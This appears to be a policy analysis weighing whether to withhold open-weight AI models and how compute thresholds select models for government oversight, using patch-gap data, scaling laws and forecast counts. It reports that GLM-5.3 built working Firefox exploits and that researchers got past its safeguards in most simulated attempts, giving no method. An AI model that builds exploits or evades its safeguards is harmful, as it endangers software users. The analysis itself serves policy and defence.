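If the number of recorded flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, attackers exploit twice as many. Defenders could still prevent most of the harm by fixing a small minority of flaws first, if they could tell which ones. The share might also rise now that anyone can download a model that builds exploits. A clear rise in the year after GLM-5.3's release would be good evidence that withholding such models protects people.

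Counting fixed and unfixed flaws can show whether maintainers make repairs within the lag. If people report flaws at a steady pace for seven months and each repair takes three months, maintainers will have fixed a little over half of the flaws by the end. If they have fixed far fewer, repairs typically take longer than three months, which is the short end of the range for the lag.

Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before users receive it, which gives attackers time to study the changed code, work out the flaw and exploit it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with the Firefox browser. It produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious web page, but Firefox has more than 200 million users.

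Whether a longer lag helps depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Suppose they learn of a batch of flaws on the day a closed model appears, and fix the same fraction of the remaining flaws each week. The table shows how many flaws would still be unfixed when an equally capable open model arrives.

| Time to fix half the flaws | Still open after 3 months | Still open after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
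| Two weeks | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| Three months | 50% | 25% |
| Five years | 97% | 93% |

Three extra months make a big difference only in the middle row, because defenders in the top row have nearly finished anyway and those in the bottom row have barely started. Much industrial equipment belongs near the bottom. A security specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* says that security cameras, door controls and building systems are rarely patched, and that their owners often don't know what they have.

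Attackers may not need new flaws. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no increase by mid-September in attacks using flaws unknown to the software's makers, and suggests that criminals still have plenty of old flaws to exploit, some known for years. If so, the best use of the lag is to get people to install fixes that are already available.

### Biology takes longer

Most biological defences also belong in the bottom row. The fastest Covid-19 vaccine programmes took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to first authorisation, even with enormous funding and a known target. Nobody can start developing a vaccine against a virus that an attacker has yet to choose. Governments can stockpile masks, improve ventilation and make DNA screening compulsory without knowing the virus, but these measures take money, construction or legislation,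 and few governments finish them in six months.

There is no sign that the lag in biology is long enough to make up for this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind leading closed models on both biological and hacking tasks.

Withholding a model that makes epidemics more likely may still be worthwhile, because it avoids a few months of added risk. But when those months end, the world will be almost as vulnerable as before unless defences were already being built. A government that expects open models to help with biological weapons should therefore start building defences now, whatever any single developer does with its weights. The laboratory trials provide evidence of how urgent this is.

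### Waiting before an irreversible choice

A developer that withholds its weights can publish them later, but it can't recall them once they are published. This is a reason to wait only if the developer might learn something that would change its mind.

Suppose a developer thinks a model is 90% likely to be harmless, and that publishing scores 10 if it is and −50 if it isn't. Publishing today scores 4 on average, which beats the 0 from never publishing. Waiting to test the model lowers the score from publishing by 1. If the test shows whether the model is harmless, the developer will publish only if it is, and the average rises to 8.1. If the test reveals nothing, the developer will publish anyway and score 3 on average, so waiting was a mistake. Waiting also loses much of its value if a rival publishes an equal model before the test is finished, since the harm then happens anyway.

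In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work while selected security partners used the model under controlled conditions, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights. Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts, though Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the comparison. The two weeks may have given the partners a useful start on repairs, but a delay helps with the release decision only if a bad enough result would stop the release.

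Developers also learn from each other's releases. Lambert treats GLM-5.3 as a test of the warnings about Anthropic's Mythos Preview. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence of harm and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" had Mythos Preview leaked as open weights in April. A few weeks later, after a run of critical flaws and reported hacks, Lambert largely stood by this, but nervously, and doubted that "fine" was the right word. A month is evidently too short a test, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool. An April leak would also have left defenders without the five months of work that came before GLM-5.3, so calm in September is weak evidence of what such a leak would have done.

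### The case for publishing

Open weights have large benefits, some of which are impossible to get any other way. A hospital or a ministry can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to anyone. A business can adapt the model and rely on it, because the developer can't later change it or switch it off. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings and retrain it, which some safety research requires. AISI lists these benefits and says its staff do some research of this kind.

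Lower cost is the best-quantified benefit of open models. On hacking tasks that two models both solved every time, AISI found that the closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at advertised prices and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group said that companies across industries benefit, partly through lower AI costs. Competition should spread the savings further, since a company selling a closed model can't charge much more than its advantage over a free one is worth, but the same low prices also help attackers.

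Some people who fear losing control of far more capable AI systems think that publishing models able to help amateurs make biological weapons may do more good than harm, even though they accept that it could kill many people. They argue that publishing lets researchers outside the big companies work on safety and shows the public and governments what AI can do. GovAI estimates that AI that gave many graduates this kind of help would cause about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people, so publishing would need to lower its annual probability by only 1.5 in a million to offset those deaths.

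That is a serious argument, but open weights also help people outside the big companies make AI more capable. If this raised the probability of catastrophe by 1.5 in a million, publishing would have no offsetting benefit. Nobody can measure an effect that small in either direction. The argument also weakens if companies give outside safety researchers thorough access to closed models, and most of its supporters would drop it once a model could greatly speed up AI research.

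Other parts of the case depend on things people could measure. Economists could estimate how much customers save, and how far closed models' prices fall when a comparable open model appears. Someone could survey safety researchers about which projects needed downloadable weights and which could have used supervised access. Surveys before and after a major release could test whether it changes what the public knows about AI.

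It also matters which models produce the benefits. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, an advocate of open models, describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. A rule that covered only the most capable models would not affect those farmers. The relevant benefit, like the relevant harm, is what one more release adds to the open models people already have.

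### When restraint stops mattering

A short lag reduces both the harms and the benefits of withholding weights. If an equally capable open model will appear in three months, the public and attackers both go without those abilities for only three months. So a short lag alone doesn't show that a developer should publish.

What tips the balance is anything that doesn't shrink with the lag. Withholding may have a one-off cost *F*, such as customers who settle on a rival's model and never come back. Let *r* be the expected harm that withholding avoids each month and *b* the benefit the public loses each month. If *r* is greater than *b*, then leaving aside any lasting gains from repairs:

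**Break-even lag = F / (r − b)**

With invented values of 6 for *F*, 3 for *r* and 1 for *b*, the break-even lag is three months. Raschka's estimate of the lag for the best open model would make withholding and releasing almost equally good, while a lag of six or seven months, as Lee and Barry found for hacking, would favour withholding. Repairs that outlast the lag lower the break-even value and can justify withholding even when *b* is greater than *r*. Repairs have these effects only if the lag is long enough for defenders to write fixes and get them installed, which takes at least a few weeks even for software that updates itself.

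Withholding a model's weights keeps its abilities scarce only until another developer publishes an equal model, which may already have happened. When Amazon published Ergo on December 1, people had been able to download the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro for almost four weeks. Unless Ergo was better at something dangerous that is not captured by the general index, withholding it would have kept nothing scarce. An American ban on open models of Ergo's level would also have failed to do so, since it would not have bound Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI. Withholding still matters for the companies with the best closed models. If one of them published its weights, everyone would get its abilities roughly three to seven months sooner than they otherwise would.

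## Whether training compute picks out the models that need oversight

Developers release far too many models for a government to test them all for dangers before they are published, so it has to choose which to examine. Several laws use a compute threshold for this. A developer whose training run passes a set amount of compute (10^25 FLOP in the European Union) has to notify the authorities, test the model and take precautions. Critics are largely right that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do, but a threshold can still work well.

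Training compute can be a poor predictor of how capable a model is and still be a good way to choose which models to test. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of them above the compute threshold, and six of those 20 are dangerous. Compute is a poor predictor here, since 14 of the 20 are harmless and the largest may not be the most capable. But if none of the other 980 is dangerous, testing the 20 finds every dangerous model. The threshold fails as a screen only if too many dangerous models fall below it.

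How many is too many depends on the cost of oversight. If overseeing a model costs *c* and catching a dangerous one is worth *B*, oversight is worthwhile when the chance *p* that the model is dangerous exceeds a break-even value:

**Break-even p = c / B**

If *c* is $2 million, roughly the cost of the laboratory trial with beginners, and *B* is an invented $1 billion, the break-even value of *p* is 0.2%, or about two dangerous models among the 980. The government should also test the models below the line, or find a better trigger, if more than that are dangerous, and leave them alone if fewer are.

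### Why lawmakers chose compute

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers found that loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern they call a scaling law. In a simple form:

**L(C) = E + A / C^α**

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to their experiments. Models with lower loss also tended to be more capable, so lawmakers could use compute to roughly estimate a model's abilities before it existed.

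Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out the case for using it in law. A developer can calculate the figure in advance, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders can check the developer's figure. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would use 53,000 of those chips for a week, and a company that rents out chips would notice. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold mostly spares small developers.

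Heim and Koessler called training compute a crude proxy for danger. They wanted regulators to use it as an initial filter, then decide on precautions after testing the model. They also advised counting only pretraining compute, partly because later training usually took about 1% as much, but that advice is now outdated.

### More ability from a little extra training

In early 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that governments were writing laws around pretraining just as companies were finding other ways to improve their models. The most important was reasoning training, in which the developer gives a pretrained model problems with checkable answers and uses reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning that solves them. The model learns to work through a problem at length before it answers.

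In a 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated the effect by comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model they believe OpenAI built from it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of a graduate-level science test, and from 50% to 95% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4o, and the writers judged that using the same amount for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

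The link between the two models is a guess, and o1 also uses more compute when it answers, so training alone may not explain the whole gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the use of reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and greater inference compute all began to grow rapidly within a few months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, we can at least compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

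Compute predicted capability badly here, since a tenth more of it produced a gain that used to require a much larger model. This matters less when compute is used only as a screen, because if GPT-4o's pretraining was already above the threshold, o1 was above it too. The problem arises when the original model falls just short. A pretraining run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP plus a tenth for reasoning training comes to 9.9 × 10^24, so the developer stays under the European threshold with a model that may perform like one well above it.

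Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training lets a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of reasoning training matches $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the older kind of post-training. OpenAI appears to have taken advantage of this with GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks although it probably took less compute to train.

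A compute threshold between those two models would have covered the weaker one and missed the stronger one, while a lower threshold would have covered both. The tenfold difference is therefore a reason to lower the threshold, but it doesn't make compute useless as a screen.

The compute savings from reasoning training also shrink as developers scale it up. When reasoning training uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer can increase it tenfold and hardly change the total. By Epoch AI's estimates, the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every four months in 2025, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training goes from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in less than a year, after which any further increase noticeably raises the total. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), xAI reportedly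 reached that point with Grok 4, which used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A law that counts both stages would count this growth, but one that followed Heim and Koessler's advice would not.

### Small models with large models behind them

A developer can also make a small model much better by training it on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. This is called distillation, and it can take very little compute. The article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Meta used a much larger model, Behemoth, to help train its smaller Llama 4 models.

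Large models can also write a smaller model's training data. Generating this data for Microsoft's phi-4, mostly with GPT-4o, took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4. Other models grade answers during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI researchers credited such a grading system with helping their model win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The EU's law counts compute used to generate training data but not compute used to build the grading models. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, counted neither.

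A regulator who looks only at a small model's own training run will see none of this. But each of these small models learned from a large one, which is probably above the compute threshold. A government that has tested the teacher knows a good deal about what the student might be able to do. It could require developers to report which models theirs learned from, then examine any student whose teacher was dangerous.

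Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total would be a clumsy way to do this. If a company distilled ten models from one that took 10^26 FLOP, all ten would be counted above 10^26, including one small enough to run on a phone. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, suggests counting everything that contributes directly to changes in the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. That leaves some hard cases, but a regulator who only needs to decide whether to test a model can work with a rough count.

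Tracing a model's teachers, the models whose outputs it was trained on, works only if the regulator can identify them. A company may never release the large model it used to train a smaller one, and a developer that copied another company's model has a strong incentive to hide the copying. The evidence on such copying matters most for the choice about foreign access.

Ord describes a way to improve a model without a larger model to teach it. A developer lets the model think about hard problems for a long time, trains it to reach the same answers quickly, and repeats this with the improved model. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned in a similar way by playing against itself. It is unclear how much this method can improve language models, since many of their tasks have no equivalent of winning a game.

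The thinking a model does to produce its own training data uses compute, so a law that counts data generation should count most of it. But this thinking is getting cheaper. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests falls about 73-fold a year, although the estimate varies enormously with the method. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which would not affect a count of operations. The rest comes from smaller models and fewer tokens, which would let a developer do more of this self-training below the compute threshold. It is hard to tell from outside whether companies already do this on a large scale.

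### How far thinking longer replaces training

A count of training compute cannot include inference compute, because users add it after training ends. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the main compute thresholds attach no duties to inference, and concludes that they are useful for an initial screen but not enough by themselves.

A training-compute threshold could miss models that need oversight, because a model below it might match one above it when given enough compute at inference. Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. The gains often level off after a few such increases.

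Ruiloba Portilla checked this against public test results during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed banning training runs above a compute threshold. The analysis groups models by training compute, averages the ten best results at each level of output tokens, and finds how many tokens each group needs to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. One group needed 111,300 tokens, while a group with a tenth as much training compute needed 1.6 million.

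According to the post, this cuts training compute by a factor of ten but increases inference compute by 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25. But the larger of the two token counts is only about 14 times the smaller, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, so either the 1.4 figure or one of the counts must be wrong. Both 1.4 and 1.16 fall within the range of one to two orders of magnitude from the older research that the post cites, so the general conclusion still holds. If the counts are right, though, replacing training with longer thinking takes less extra inference compute than the post suggests.

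Making up for less training with more inference may take less compute than the analysis suggests, because the analysis counts tokens and small models do less arithmetic per token. If a developer cuts training compute to a tenth by shrinking the model and its training data in equal proportion, the model has about a third of the parameters. Writing 14 times as many tokens with it would then take only four or five times as much inference compute.

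Even so, extra thinking can replace only a limited amount of training. If replacing each factor of ten in training takes 14 times as many tokens, replacing a factor of a thousand would take nearly 3,000 times as many. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, performance levelled off well before extra thinking could close a gap that large, and models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. Extra thinking could therefore plausibly replace a factor of ten in training, and possibly a hundred on some tasks, but a thousand looks out of reach.

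The data are limited, though. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute, so many of the figures are estimates. The tests are mostly in science and mathematics, and the exchange rate comes from one score on one test.

The rate varies between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared the two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. The larger model gained about five times as much from each increase in thinking on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of using tools to help customers. Larger models generally had the advantage on harder tests, which is mildly reassuring because the tasks that worry regulators tend to be hard.

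Hacking may be an exception. Ord expects extra inference to help most when answers are easy to check, and a hacker can see whether an exploit works. A weak model might break into a system by succeeding just once in a thousand attempts. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis covers single runs of each test and leaves out repeated attempts, so it could understate what small models can do in hacking.

A model that needs more inference compute to reach some ability is harder to use at scale. If it needs 100 times as much, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. This hinders an attacker who needs millions of answers but does little to stop one who needs a single very good answer. Regulators should therefore test a model with as much inference compute as a determined attacker could use.

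Tools also make models more capable without any training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a model a much better programmer by giving it access to files and programs. If tools helped every model equally, they would leave the ranking by compute unchanged but push more models past the level of ability that worries people. The regulator could respond by testing models with good tools and lowering the compute threshold. If tools instead helped small models catch up with large ones, compute would become a less reliable way to pick out the models that need oversight.

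### What OpenAI's pretraining losses add

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5, which AI companies rarely disclose. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that companies should use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. OpenAI took text from its own code that the models had not trained on and recorded the probability each model gave to every token that actually came next. If p_i is the probability for token *i* and there are N tokens, then:

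**Loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i**

Perplexity is *e* raised to that number. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

Pretraining compute was a poor guide to ability for several years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from training after pretraining and from reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

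Pretraining then started to matter again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of 13 models, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) treats the record as support for the view that pretraining never hit a wall. Epoch AI's forecast that OpenAI would return to larger training runs after GPT-5 is also consistent with this.

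The scaling law alone would not produce such a change if compute had kept growing at a steady rate. When compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss above E shrinks by the same proportion, so each year's fall should be smaller than the last. Something else must have changed. OpenAI might have increased its compute much faster, or found better data and methods that get more out of the same compute.

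These explanations have opposite implications for a compute threshold. If OpenAI's new models are better because their training runs are much larger, they are further above the threshold than ever, and it still works as a screen. If they are better because training has become more efficient, other developers will eventually learn to build similar models below the threshold. Knowing the training compute behind each of the 13 models would help a lot in determining which explanation is right.

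The sudden acceleration most likely has more than one cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research to a series of larger runs. If so, the acceleration is mostly catching up, and it would be a mistake to extend the new trend far into the future. Part of the acceleration may also be a measurement artefact, because OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

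Efficiency gains are large over longer periods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved the models as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and better model designs as much as 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44 times over six years, or nearly a doubling every year.

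At that rate, models trained just below a fixed compute threshold would improve each year by as much as if their developers had almost doubled the compute. But Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold. They suspect that careful data selection helps large models less, because large models have room to learn from worse text too. They also suspect that better designs mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible.

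Erben and colleagues would avoid this problem by using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, instead of tracking a fixed level of ability. That suits a government whose main fear is that a model will do something no model has done before. It is less suited to a government worried about biological weapons, because a model that can help make them is just as dangerous after it drops out of the top 20.

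### Loss and capability tests as triggers

A law could use loss as its trigger instead of compute. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with half the compute, the model's loss stays the same, so a loss threshold would not go out of date as methods improve. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Any loss threshold that let GPT-4o through would have let o3 through too. Lorica reports another objection from Anthropic, that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

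Companies also divide text into tokens differently and measure loss on different text, so a regulator could not compare their figures without a common test. Loss has also started to diverge from ability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, OpenAI's loss figures break sharply from their earlier trend while two capability indexes do not. METR hypothesizes that a difference in how well models use a large number of output tokens explains the gap. Loss therefore looks more useful as a supplement to compute than as a replacement.

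Testing what a model can do is the more obvious alternative, since ability is much closer to what regulators care about. Caputo explains that European law already allows this. Passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities. Caputo still expected regulators to rely mainly on the compute threshold in practice, because an office with a small staff needs a way to choose which models to examine.

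The main weakness of a pure capability trigger is that somebody has to test a model before knowing whether the law applies to it, and thorough tests cost far more than adding up FLOP. Testing also has to wait until there is a model to test, when the developer's staff may already be using it, whereas the developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins. Erben and colleagues also point out that companies update their models so often that it is hard to say when a new model begins, and a capability trigger would need fresh tests after every important change.

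Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in a METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. A test that is too easy can't distinguish a dangerous model from one that is merely capable.

Regulators can avoid most of these problems by using compute to decide which models to test, and test results to decide which precautions to require. If they can also designate models below the compute threshold for oversight, that limits the damage when the threshold misses a model that needs it, though designation comes too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

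A regulator can't apply any trigger to a model it doesn't know exists. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could spread large training runs over many sites to avoid detection, so governments can't rely on spotting huge data centres and need other ways to discover undeclared training. This is a serious enforcement problem, but it isn't a reason to prefer capability tests, because a company that hides a training run won't volunteer the model for testing either.

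### The model that would defeat the screen

A government should stop using training compute to decide which models need oversight if it finds a dangerous general-purpose model that was trained with far less compute than the threshold and did not learn from a larger model. If the model had learned from a larger one, the regulator would have found it by tracing the models it learned from. A narrow model, such as one for designing proteins, would call for a separate rule, because some specialised models may be dangerous with very little compute, and Heim and Koessler always meant other laws to cover those.

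How far a dangerous model sits below the line matters because lowering the line to catch it brings in other models too. Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 models, a line ten times lower would cover 200 of them instead of 20. Overseeing 200 models at $2 million each would cost $400 million a year, which a government might accept if it expected to catch even one more dangerous model and valued doing so at $1 billion. If the dangerous model sat a hundred times below the line, the threshold might have to cover nearly all 1,000 models and would no longer help select which ones to oversee. Reasoning training and longer thinking each seem able to replace about a factor of ten in training compute, so together they could produce a dangerous model that far below the line if their effects fully added up. Their effects probably overlap, because much of what reasoning training teaches a model is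 how to use longer thinking.

Nobody appears to have documented a clear case, but that is only weak reassurance because regulators mostly examine models above the threshold. Random checks wouldn't help much. If a government tested 100 of the 980 smaller models and found nothing, the rest could still easily include 20 dangerous ones, ten times the break-even number.

It would be better to run cheap benchmarks on all the models and then closely examine any that scored far higher than their training compute would suggest. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would be a good first choice because it can build complete exploits and anyone can download it for testing. Investigators would need a reliable estimate of its training compute and a record from Z.ai of which other models it learned from. If it used a hundredth of the threshold and learned from no larger model, lawmakers should replace the compute threshold with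 a short set of tests that every developer has to run.

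## Where to set a compute threshold

A government that uses training compute to choose which models to oversee still needs a number. The main candidates run from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. Lowering the line brings in the models between the old number and the new one, so the choice depends on what those models are like. If there are *n* of them, and *p* is again the chance that a model is dangerous, *B* the value of catching a dangerous one and *c* the cost of overseeing a model, then:

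**Value of lowering the line = n × (p × B − c)**

Whether changing the threshold is good depends on *p* and *c*. The number of extra models, *n*, which people often quote when they argue about thresholds, affects only the size of the benefit or harm, unless the regulator has so few staff that extra models crowd out proper work on the others.

### The lines in force and in draft

Europe, California and New York have set compute thresholds in law. Anthropic (2026) proposed another in a June framework for legislation, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international ban with a much lower threshold.

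| Law or proposal | Training compute | Company size | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Any | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Any, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents; larger companies also publish and follow a safety framework |
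| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Test for four catastrophic risks, publish the results, hire an independent evaluator, secure the model, report incidents within 15 days |
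| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10^24 | Any | Do not train the model |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's law, SB 315, with the California and New York laws because all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Congress may replace the states' compute thresholds with a federal one. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, with a draft that Anthropic circulated in the autumn. Both would override the three state laws on frontier AI and require developers to use outside evaluators, but only the FRONTIER Act would require the evaluators to be licensed. If Congress set the threshold at 10^25 operations, federal law would cover models trained with a tenth of the compute that California's threshold now requires.

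### How many models each line would catch

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total compute the world will use for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 30% to 40% of it to training models for release, then divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) worked from the size of the largest training run and the usual spread of models below it.

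| Forecast | Line | Date | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's run from its scenario for slow investment to its scenario for very fast investment.

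In April 2025, there were about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, two of which were above 10^26. Kumar and Manning's median projection is 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. To reach that total, developers would have to release an average of about 37 a year, whereas the first 30 took them roughly two years after GPT-4. If the total is growing towards the median at a steady percentage rate, it should now be a little over 60, but nobody appears to have published a count for late 2026 to check this against.

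Epoch AI's list of named models stops around the middle of 2025. It contains 33 models whose training compute probably passed 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that might have. Many of the compute figures are estimates from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI checked it against models with known compute. A dozen of the 33 models are within a factor of 2.2 of the threshold. Regulators can ask developers for the true figures, so the uncertainty is mostly a problem for outsiders who want to check the forecasts.

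The number of cases a regulator handles will also differ from the number of models. Kumar and Manning point out that some Chinese models will never go on sale in Europe, and that European law may not treat video generators as general-purpose AI. But companies that modify somebody else's model may take on duties themselves. Both forecasts also leave out many obscure models, and they miss more of them the further a threshold is below the frontier.

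Compliance costs are better estimated by counting companies than by counting models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic built more than half of them. A company that already has a safety framework and a testing team for its largest model can extend them to a smaller one fairly cheaply. A lower threshold would therefore mostly burden companies whose largest model falls between the two candidate thresholds.

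### The dispute over 10^25

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this complaint about Anthropic's draft bill the day after Politico published it in October 2026. In a post included in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

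Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He said small developers would have to pay for safeguards designed for much more advanced systems, a cost that rich companies could absorb more easily.

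Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier, and that start-ups can reach it. Two of the companies on Epoch AI's list, Inflection and Mistral, were young start-ups when they trained models with about that much compute.

But neither was earning close to $500 million at the time. Anthropic's framework would have exempted them, because it covers only developers that meet the revenue or spending test as well as the compute line. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted in June that few developers would qualify. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the October draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the bill kept the company test, it would spare nearly every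 start-up, so Sacks's objection would be fair only if the bill used the compute line alone.

A model's distance from the frontier is also a poor measure of its danger, because a dangerous model stays dangerous after larger ones appear. Sacks would need to show that models between 10^25 and the frontier are harmless, or so rarely dangerous that overseeing them isn't worthwhile. Anthropic would need to show that they are dangerous often enough to justify oversight. Knowing the training compute of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would also help. If it falls between 10^25 and 10^26, Europe's threshold would cover at least one worrying model that California's would miss.

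### The cost figures that would settle it

Neither side has published figures for what compliance would cost a small developer. The medians in Kumar and Manning's forecast put about 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26 by the end of 2028. At the earlier figure of $2 million a model, overseeing all 84 would cost $168 million. If catching a dangerous model is worth $1 billion, the invented figure used earlier, a government that saw even a one-in-five chance of a dangerous model among the 84 should choose the lower threshold. If oversight cost $20 million a model, the government would have to expect about 1.7 dangerous models to justify that choice. If it expected exactly one, the break-even cost would be about $12 million a model.

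A rough estimate of the cost is therefore enough for anyone who thinks the models between the thresholds are almost certainly harmless, or that several of them are dangerous. People whose views fall between those two need real data, especially on small companies. Anthropic says its published framework for complying with California's law largely reflects practices it had followed for years, so its added costs are probably a poor guide to what a company starting without such practices would spend.

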